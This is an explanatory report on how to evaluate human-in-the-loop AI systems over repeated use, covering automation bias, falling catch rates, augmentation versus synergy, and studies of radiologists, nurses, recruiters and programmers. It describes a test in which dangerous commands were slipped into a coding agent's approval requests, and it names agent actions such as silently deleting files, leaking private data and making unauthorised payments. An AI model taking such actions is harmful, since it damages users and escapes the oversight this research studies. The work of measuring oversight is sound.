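# Testing whether human-in-the-loop AI systems stay reliable with repeated use

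## What a human-in-the-loop system is, and how an average can hide a decline

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews, uses or can overrule an AI's outputs before or while they take effect. Companies and regulators often present this person as the safeguard against the AI's mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to three older fields. In aviation the human prevents accidents, in the debate over autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human gives feedback that a model learns from. How well the safeguard works depends on what the person does with the AI's output, and a person may treat the thousandth output quite differently from the first.

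For instance, a radiologist reads a brain scan on which an AI has marked a possible aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel. The radiologist can accept the mark, dismiss it, or find an aneurysm the AI missed.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a scenario in which a night-shift nurse uses an AI dashboard that scores each patient's risk. The dashboard rates one patient as low risk, and the nurse moves on to others. Minutes later, the patient's oxygen level plunges. The AI had missed a slow rise in heart rate over several hours. The nurse never weighs the score against the evidence, because the low score led the nurse to focus on other patients.

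An AI coding agent is a program that carries out many steps by itself but needs a programmer's approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The company published this result to promote an automatic reviewer that replaces the requests. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so programmers at work may well do better.

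### The basic terms

*Combined performance* is how well the person and the AI do the real task together, measured on the final decision, such as the diagnosis in the report, the care the patient got, or the command that ran. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that the person notices and corrects. Anthropic's 13.6% is a catch rate for one kind of error. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that assesses teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors planted by the researchers and 10% of the correct outputs.

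People's own sense of how well they check is a poor substitute for this measurement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific work they were reviewing.

*Reliance* is the degree to which a person's final decision follows the AI's output, whether or not the output is right. The 97% approval rate measures reliance. Designers want high reliance when the output is correct, so the rate is hard to interpret until someone separates the good commands from the bad ones.

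Two of the terms describe ways reliance goes wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, including one's own correct judgment, as when a radiologist sees a normal vessel but reports an aneurysm because the AI marked one. *Complacency* is reduced checking of an automated system that has seemed dependable, as when a programmer no longer reads the commands. The two overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, traces both to how people divide their attention and reports both in experts as well as novices. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name and, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the 2010 review concluded that training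 and instructions do not prevent it.

*Skill loss*, or deskilling, is a decline in what a person can do without the AI after working with it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the term only for skills that a person once had and lost through disuse, which excludes a trainee who never learned to read a scan unaided. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), drawing on earlier work on AI assistants and aviation, warns that people may not notice the loss in themselves.

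*Drift* is a change over time in the AI's accuracy, caused by changed inputs, changed practice or a changed model. It can happen without any change to the software. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a program that always gives the same output for the same input can still drift when the pattern of disease among patients shifts. So the person and the AI can each get better or worse while the other stays the same, and a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

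### A worked example

Suppose that people always accept a correct AI output, and that whenever they catch an error they put it right. If the AI is right on a share *a* of cases and people catch a share *c* of its errors, then

combined accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and wrong on 100. People catch 60 of the 100 errors, which leaves 40 wrong decisions, so the AI and people together are right on 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 96% of cases. Some months later, the developer has improved the AI so that it is right on 950 cases, but people have grown used to it and catch only 10 of its 50 errors. That still leaves 40 wrong decisions, and the combined accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 96%. Anyone who tracks only this average will miss that the share of errors people catch has fallen from 60% to 20%.

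Suppose the cases then get harder, because the hospital buys a new scanner or the programmer moves to an unfamiliar project, and the AI is right on only 80% of them. The early reviewers would have reached 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92% accuracy, but the later ones reach 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 84%. That is 160 wrong decisions in 1,000 instead of 80.

| Period | AI right | Errors people catch | Combined accuracy | Combined accuracy if the AI falls to 80% |
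|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 60% | 96% | 92% |
| Later | 95% | 20% | 96% | 84% |

The gap follows from the formula, because the combination loses 1 − *c* percentage points of accuracy for every point the AI loses. That is 0.4 of a point with the early reviewers and 0.8 with the later ones. So although the two teams have the same overall accuracy, a drop in the AI's accuracy lowers the later team's accuracy by twice as much. If the AI had improved a little further, to 96%, people could have stopped checking altogether and the average would still have been 96%.

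These numbers are invented, but an experiment supports the idea that people check less when the AI is better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each, and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on the CVs, were more likely to select the AI's choice automatically, and were less accurate than recruiters with the lower-quality AI. Dell'Acqua explains this with a small economic model. Checking a candidate takes effort, so a recruiter does it only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt to make the effort worthwhile, which happens less often when the signal is more precise. The experiment supports this mechanism, but it compared different people over a single batch of CVs, so it does not test whether the same person checks less over months.

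The example also assumes better reviewers than a real team would have. People sometimes overrule correct outputs. If they did so 10% of the time, the rate at which the *EduPanel* experts disagreed with correct assessments, the early team's result would drop from 96% to 87% (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60), which is worse than the AI alone. The catch rate would probably also fall as the work got harder, because cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for the person too, so both the 92% and the 84% could be too high.

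### What the average conceals

An average can conceal change over time, differences between conditions, and what happens when the AI fails.

Of these, change over time is the clearest in the worked example, where the catch rate fell by two thirds while the combined accuracy stayed the same. A short study at either date would have measured 96% accuracy and missed the decline. An average can also hide a decline within a single study. Anthropic's 13.6% figure combines testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session with testers who saw it late, and those who saw it late refused it less often.

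Pooling results from unlike people or unlike cases can hide differences between conditions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On the scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The pooled rate fell from 62% to 44%, which describes none of the three groups and would mislead a hospital staffed mainly by any one of them. With 30 readings in each group, the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. The AI's confidence can also matter. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which people became more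 accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

An average also mixes cases the AI gets right with cases it gets wrong, and people can behave very differently on the two. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separated them for 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the 46 questions the AI had right, but produced no meaningful gain on the 76 it had wrong. AI help can also make people's performance worse. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The result does not describe a normal day in a clinic, because the researchers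 deliberately filled the test set with AI errors to have enough such cases to measure the effect. In AI Frontiers, researchers make the same criticism of standard safety evaluations, writing that "average gains can mask rare but severe failures". They built Joint Activity Testing, a method that varies how well the AI performs and observes what people do.

### Where this matters most

When AI errors are rare, even a large decline in performance on them barely changes the average. If cancers missed by the AI make up 1% of a test set, a fall of 32 percentage points on those cases lowers the overall average by about a third of a point. Few studies could distinguish that change from chance.

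Rarity can also make people miss more of what they are looking for. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and the miss rate fell as such cells became more common. At the 10% level, the typical student was wrong more often than right about a cancerous cell, so a majority vote missed even more of them as the number of voters grew. Someone reviewing a very good AI is in a similar position, searching many correct outputs for an occasional wrong one, although the students were looking for cells rather than an AI's mistakes. If the effect carries over, reviewers who try just as hard could still catch a smaller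 share of errors as an AI improves, because the errors become rarer.

The severity and reversibility of errors also matter, because average accuracy counts every error equally. A clumsy variable name counts as much as a deleted customer database, although the programmer can fix the name the next day. Mitchell and colleagues list kinds of action that make oversight of agents urgent, including silently deleting files, leaking private data and making unauthorised payments. A reviewer who notices one of these an hour later is too late to prevent the harm.

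### The case for averages

The average is still a useful statistic. Estimating one overall figure takes far fewer cases than estimating separate figures for each group of users and each kind of AI error. A buyer can use the average to compare two products, and a hospital can use it to compare this year with last. If the study uses a realistic mix of cases, the average also shows whether the system does more good than harm overall, which is what most people want to know first.

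The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which Sánchez also reviews, supports the use of human-in-the-loop systems. Among 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screening rounds, which indicate what screening missed, were no more common with the AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). These are averages over an ordinary screening population, in which the AI made mistakes at their natural rate, and they are stronger evidence of benefit than any small laboratory study could provide. But they don't show whether the radiologists' checking changed during the trial.

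Sometimes nobody has calculated even a system's average performance. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not see these error rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

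For many low-stakes uses, the average is enough. *AI Mismatches* (2025) sorts AI applications by how severe their errors are and how easily people can spot them. Applications with severe, hard-to-detect errors need a full risk mitigation programme, while those with mild, obvious errors, such as some creative tools, may need none.

Performance can also improve with use. The recruiters to whom Dell'Acqua gave the lower-quality AI learned to work with it and improved over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run with fully automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. The greater use of automatic approval could reflect growing complacency, or experienced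 users may have stopped approving every step and chosen to watch and step in when something looks wrong, which could be the better way to supervise. The figures do not show whether the interruptions caught real errors, and the 2010 review found that simple practice does not cure complacency. Decline is therefore a hypothesis, and an evaluator should design a test that could detect improvement just as easily.

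Such an evaluator first decides what to compare the person and the AI with. The evaluator then tests different users, at different sites and on different kinds of case, with AI output that is right, mediocre or wrong, and checks that the AI behaves consistently. Next, the evaluator measures the same people repeatedly, over periods from a single shift to many months, in a study large enough to estimate a trend. Some of these tests are done without the AI. The evaluator keeps measuring after deployment, and decides in advance which results would be bad enough to act on.

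## Choosing the comparison: the person alone, the AI alone and the two together

An evaluator needs to score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same kind of task. Researchers call each condition an arm of the study. Whether the AI helps the person and whether the person helps the AI are separate questions that often have different answers.

### What each arm adds

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to read a medical scenario and work out which conditions the patient might have and how urgently the patient needed care. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant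 condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group.

Each arm of the study prevented a different mistake. A health service that saw only the models' score of 94.9% on their own might have offered them to the public. Without the control group, nobody would have known that people did better with a search engine than with the models. A health service that saw only the results for the two groups of people might have blamed the models' medical knowledge and bought a more knowledgeable model, when the problem was largely in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out needed information. Users also often left correct suggestions out of their final answers.

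A study that doesn't test the AI alone can also make a system look unhelpful when its AI makes much better decisions than its users. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). But *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the model was good at the task and the physicians gained little from having it.

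The evaluator also has to define "alone". Bean and colleagues gave the models a complete scenario written by doctors, which no patient at home would type, so 94.9% is closer to an upper limit than to what a real service would score. An AI-alone arm meant to represent a real alternative should give the AI only the information it would have in use. The person-alone arm should let people use their ordinary tools, because comparing the AI with a person relying only on memory would make the AI look better than it is.

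### Augmentation and synergy

Write *H* for the score of the person alone, *A* for the AI alone and *T* for the two together. Then

augmentation = *T* − *H*

synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*)

where max(*H*, *A*) is the larger of the two scores. Suppose the person alone is right on 80% of cases, the AI alone on 90%, and the two together on 86%. Augmentation is 86 − 80 = +6 percentage points, and synergy is 86 − 90 = −4 points. Over 1,000 cases, the team makes 60 fewer errors than the person would alone and 40 more than the AI would alone. A vendor could truthfully advertise the six points, and a critic could truthfully complain about the four.

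Testing the person and the AI separately also shows how much the team could gain. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right on 98%. Real errors overlap more than this because some cases are hard for everyone, so the maximum accuracy is lower. An evaluator can measure that maximum by giving both the same cases and counting those that both get wrong.

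With repeated use, augmentation or synergy can change while the team's performance stays the same. If the person's unaided score falls from 80% to 75% over a year and the team stays at 86%, augmentation rises from +6 to +11, and a loss of skill looks like a growing benefit from the AI. If instead the AI improves from 90% to 95% and the team stays at 86%, synergy falls from −4 to −9. Evaluators should therefore report all three scores each time, not just the differences.

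### What experiments have found

The usual starting point is the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Because some experiments measured accuracy and others time or quality, the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

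*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ is the average score of the team, *M*₂ is the average score of whatever the team is compared with, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. *J* corrects for small samples and is about 0.98 for two groups of 20 people. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the example above, a synergy of −4 points is a *g* of about −0.4 if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about −0.2 if it is 20. So *g* is useful for combining studies, but a hospital that wants to know how many patients will get a wrong diagnosis needs the original percentages.

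On average, the teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23). The average for synergy concealed large differences:

| Results included | Number of results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
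| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

In decision tasks, people chose among options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The estimate for creation tasks is compatible with no synergy, though it differs significantly from the one for decision tasks.

The difference is larger when results are split by whether the person or the AI is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and equally accurate AI on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Synergy was therefore −4 percentage points for the reviews and +9 for the birds. The researchers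 hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but reviews and birds differ in other ways too, and the experiment did not randomly vary how good people were at the task.

The overall average is a poor predictor of how any particular system will perform. Among decision tasks scored on accuracy, 44% of the results showed positive synergy. The studies are also old by the standards of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

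More recent evidence is no more encouraging on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. Augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier figure, and synergy was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, so the synergy estimate uses less than a tenth of the collection, and those experiments may be unusual. The researchers' checks on the agents' work were small.

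Conversation may make synergy easier to achieve. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People alone were right on 55.5% of questions and GPT-4o alone on 71%, and people working with GPT-4o beat both. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. (Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for the gain over the person alone, about 24 points with GPT-4o, which is augmentation under the formula above.) In a second dataset, 1,621 people saw the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. The two datasets used different questions and AI systems, so the contrast does not prove that dialogue caused the difference, but evaluators should test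 the form of interaction people will actually use.

### Whether participants had a chance to learn

A negative average could mean that people and AI combine badly, or that experimenters tested people who had only just started using the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded, for each of the 370 results, what opportunities the participants had to learn.

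The typical study was a single session of 30 trials (the median), with no practice beforehand and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. All 370 results came from artificial settings, and 332 came from single sessions. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed across trials. The other seven reported only an average over all trials.

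Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for studies with and without feedback, and with and without AI explanations. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the ranges to which their statistical model assigns 95% probability.

| Studies | Synergy without feedback (*g*) | Synergy with feedback (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |
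| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to +0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to +0.28) |

Across all studies, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Among studies with explanations, it was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations.

This pattern has a plausible mechanism. Suppose an AI marks an aneurysm and gives a bulge at a bend in a vessel as the reason. A radiologist who later learns that several such marks were false can start to distrust that explanation. Without that feedback, the same explanation may only make a false mark more persuasive.

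The re-analysis supports the claim that researchers have mostly studied beginners, and that the average of −0.23 is weak evidence about experienced users. It does not establish that feedback produces synergy. For studies with feedback, the interval includes zero both when explanations are present and when all the studies are pooled. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the pattern stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other features one at a time. The positive estimate for feedback with explanations rests on 24 results. The paper's list of feedback studies adds up to 137 results, but its text gives 98. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative, but their conclusion that explanations help "only when" people can learn from feedback is stronger than the evidence justifies.

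An evaluator should reproduce the feedback that users get at work. A programmer may learn within seconds that a command failed, while a radiologist may wait months to hear about a missed aneurysm, or never hear. Revealing the right answer after every scan would give the radiologist an unrealistic chance to improve, and hiding the result of every command would deny the programmer a normal one. To find out whether feedback itself helps, the evaluator should randomly choose which participants get it. Either way, the results should show early and late trials separately.

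### Why users' impressions cannot replace the comparison

Asking users whether the AI helps them is far cheaper than running three arms. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such impressions with measurements in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.

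The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, an error of about 40 percentage points. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The slowdown applies to skilled people working on large projects they knew well, with the tools of early 2025. METR's later work suggests it has probably reversed. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second experiment, with data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

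METR considers even these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that matters for any study of repeated use. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones for which AI saves the most time, so the true saving is probably larger than estimated. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have added to the problem.

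The longer people use an AI, the harder it becomes to observe them without it. An evaluator should measure unaided performance before an organisation introduces the AI, while people still find it normal to work without it. In later rounds, the evaluator should assign the tasks instead of letting participants choose them. METR is considering fixed tasks, along with shorter experiments and higher pay.

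In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that would take days to build by hand but matters little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between people's impressions and measured results, reported the smallest gains of any group.

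Output figures also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR staff member, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and the inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Users in 2026 may well be right that AI speeds them up, but their impressions are weak evidence of how much. Measuring speed also doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they catch.

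### Should the person be removed?

If the AI alone is right on 90% of cases and the team on 86%, keeping the person adds 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 and takes up the person's time. It therefore seems that the person should be removed. The 2024 meta-analysis gives this argument some support, since teams did clearly worse than the AI in experiments where the AI alone did better than the person alone. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro similarly said that it can be beneficial to leave some tasks to AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) rejects keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop, and asks designers to specify when a system should accept an AI's recommendation automatically. The argument will apply to more tasks as AI improves.

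Defenders of human review often appeal to accountability. A patient or loan applicant may be entitled to a decision that a person answers for, and the law may require one. Where full automation is not allowed, the AI alone is not an option, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a suitable measure. But a person can answer for a system without reviewing every case, for example by auditing a sample and hearing appeals. A reviewer who approves everything provides only nominal accountability, so an evaluator should measure the catch rate, how often the reviewer's changes make a decision better or worse, and whether the reviewer can justify a decision from the evidence without citing the AI. If auditing and appeals would satisfy the law, the evaluator should include that arrangement in the comparison too.

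Another reason to keep the person is to prevent rare, severe errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest weighting errors by their expected harm. Suppose the AI alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 2 of them are disasters, each as harmful as 100 ordinary errors. Its weighted total is 98 + 2 × 100 = 298. If the team makes 140 errors but the person prevents one of the disasters, its total is 139 + 100 = 239, so the team is better despite its negative synergy. If the person prevents neither, the team's total is 138 + 200 = 338 and the AI alone is better. This reason therefore depends on the catch rate for severe errors, which may be much lower or higher than the rate for ordinary ones. Because disasters are rare, the evaluator will usually have to plant some in the test. The evaluator should also agree the weights with the people responsible before seeing the results, since a high enough weight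 for a disaster can justify keeping almost any reviewer who ever prevents one.

The AI's accuracy can also fall when conditions change. If it dropped from 90% to 70%, a person who is right on 80% of cases alone would be the better decision-maker. This is perhaps the best argument for caution about removing people, but it assumes that the person will notice the change and stop following the AI. The evidence that people do this is mixed at best. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study of three tasks in which people with the AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data. In Riedl and Weidmann's second dataset, people who received one-way advice did worse than unaided people whenever the AI was wrong. To support the argument, an evaluator has to run all three arms again under changed conditions and record whether, and how quickly, people come to rely on the AI less.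 Because the size of the fall matters too, evaluators also test people with AI output of deliberately varied quality.

An organisation can also divide the work between the person and the AI, rather than keeping the person on every case or removing them from every case. In one experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis, an AI classified the images on which it was more confident than it predicted a person would be, and passed the rest to a person. Together they classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another experiment, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The 2026 update also found higher synergy where people and AI divided the work, but treats this as a hypothesis for new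 experiments. Dividing the work does not always help. When an AI drafted summaries of posts and people edited them, the results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 when people wrote their own. An organisation considering such a division should test it as a fourth arm, on the same cases as the other three.

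## Testing people with an AI that is right, mediocre and wrong

If an AI is right on 95 of 100 test cases, each participant sees only five errors, too few to show how that participant responds to them. An evaluator can instead choose cases so that the AI is right on some, mediocre on others and wrong on the rest, and report participants' results separately for each group of cases. A mediocre output might be a risk score of 55% for a patient who is about to collapse, or a draft report that names the right disease but omits an allergy.

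The evaluator starts with cases that have a right answer on record, such as past patients with known outcomes, runs the AI on them and sorts the cases by how good its output is. Some researchers instead write the outputs themselves and present them as an AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 7 of them used a simulated AI. Simulation lets an evaluator show the same case with a right output to half the participants and a wrong output to the other half. Real outputs don't allow this, and a real AI's mistakes may fall on cases that people also find hard. But people will meet real mistakes at work, and invented ones may be easier or harder to spot.

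The difficulty of the questions can account for most of an apparent effect of wrong AI advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 258 people answered trip-planning questions with AI advice, under six conditions that differed in complexity and type of uncertainty. When the advice was wrong, average final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the conditions, and complexity seemed to explain much of the difference. But participants had also answered before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of their first answers had varied in much the same way. On average, their accuracy on these cases fell only from 47.3% to 45.7% after the wrong advice. Without the first answers, the AI would have appeared responsible for errors that people had made before seeing its advice.

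### Recording the judgment before and after the AI's output

When a radiologist's report agrees with a correct AI mark, the AI may have changed the radiologist's mind, or the radiologist may have seen the aneurysm anyway. To tell these apart, researchers ask participants to judge the case alone, then show them the AI's output, then ask for a final judgment. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments. The informative cases are those where the first judgment and the output disagree and one of them is right:

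| First judgment | AI output | Final judgment | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that summarise these counts. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of wrong first judgments that a person corrects after seeing a right output from the AI. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of right first judgments that a person keeps after seeing a wrong output.

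RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Take again a person who is right on 80% of cases and an AI that is right on 90%, with independent errors. Over 1,000 cases, both are right on 720, only the AI is right on 180, only the person is right on 80, and both are wrong on 20. If people never change a judgment that the AI shares, and never find the right answer when both start out wrong, then

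correct final judgments = 720 + 180 × RAIR + 80 × RSR

| Reviewer | RAIR | RSR | Right on the 100 cases where the AI is wrong | Right on all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every output | 0% | 100% | 80 | 800 |
| Accepts every output | 100% | 0% | 0 | 900 |
| Chooses between them | 80% | 75% | 60 | 924 |

The reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect RSR and does best where the AI is wrong, but gains nothing from the AI and has the lowest accuracy overall. An evaluator who tested only wrong outputs would therefore rank this reviewer first, and might pick an interface that helps only because people stop using the AI. RAIR alone would be just as misleading, since the reviewer who accepts everything would score best on it.

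RSR also differs from the catch rate, because it leaves out AI errors that the person had made too. The reviewer who chooses between the two judgments has an RSR of 75% but a catch rate of 60%.

Design changes can move RAIR and RSR in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested different kinds of explanation for an AI's advice. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, ranging from almost no change to an increase of about 33% for RAIR and a decrease of about 25% for RSR. The pattern suggests that examples made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

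Asking people for a first judgment may itself protect them from bad advice. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a recommendation, among the interventions that improved reliance. If the real software shows its output as soon as a case opens, a test that asks for a judgment first could overestimate how well people will do. The evaluator can check this by adding a group that sees the output immediately and comparing its final accuracy with that of the others.

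### Joint Activity Testing with nurses

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods began developing Joint Activity Testing in 2020, for settings where an AI's mistake can be fatal. Most of their laboratory's projects had 20 to 30 participants. Their 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* had 462, of whom 450 were nursing students and 12 licensed nurses.

Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the task. Participants saw a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for those who were not. The researchers compared four versions of the display:

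1. no AI help
2. an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
3. AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
4. both the prediction and the annotations

Across the cases, the AI's predictions ranged from very accurate to very misleading. The three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that, compared with working without AI, nurses performed 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

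These percentages express the change in nurses' concern relative to how well nurses without AI told emergencies from other patients, not the share of decisions that were wrong. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A misleading prediction that made performance on an emergency 100% worse would lower the rating by 3 points, to 4, so nurses would be no more worried about that patient than about a stable one. A loss can exceed 100% because the rating can fall further. At 120% worse, it would be 3.4, and nurses would worry less about the emergency than about a stable patient.

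Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. A developer who hopes an explanation will expose the AI's mistakes should therefore test it on cases the AI gets wrong.

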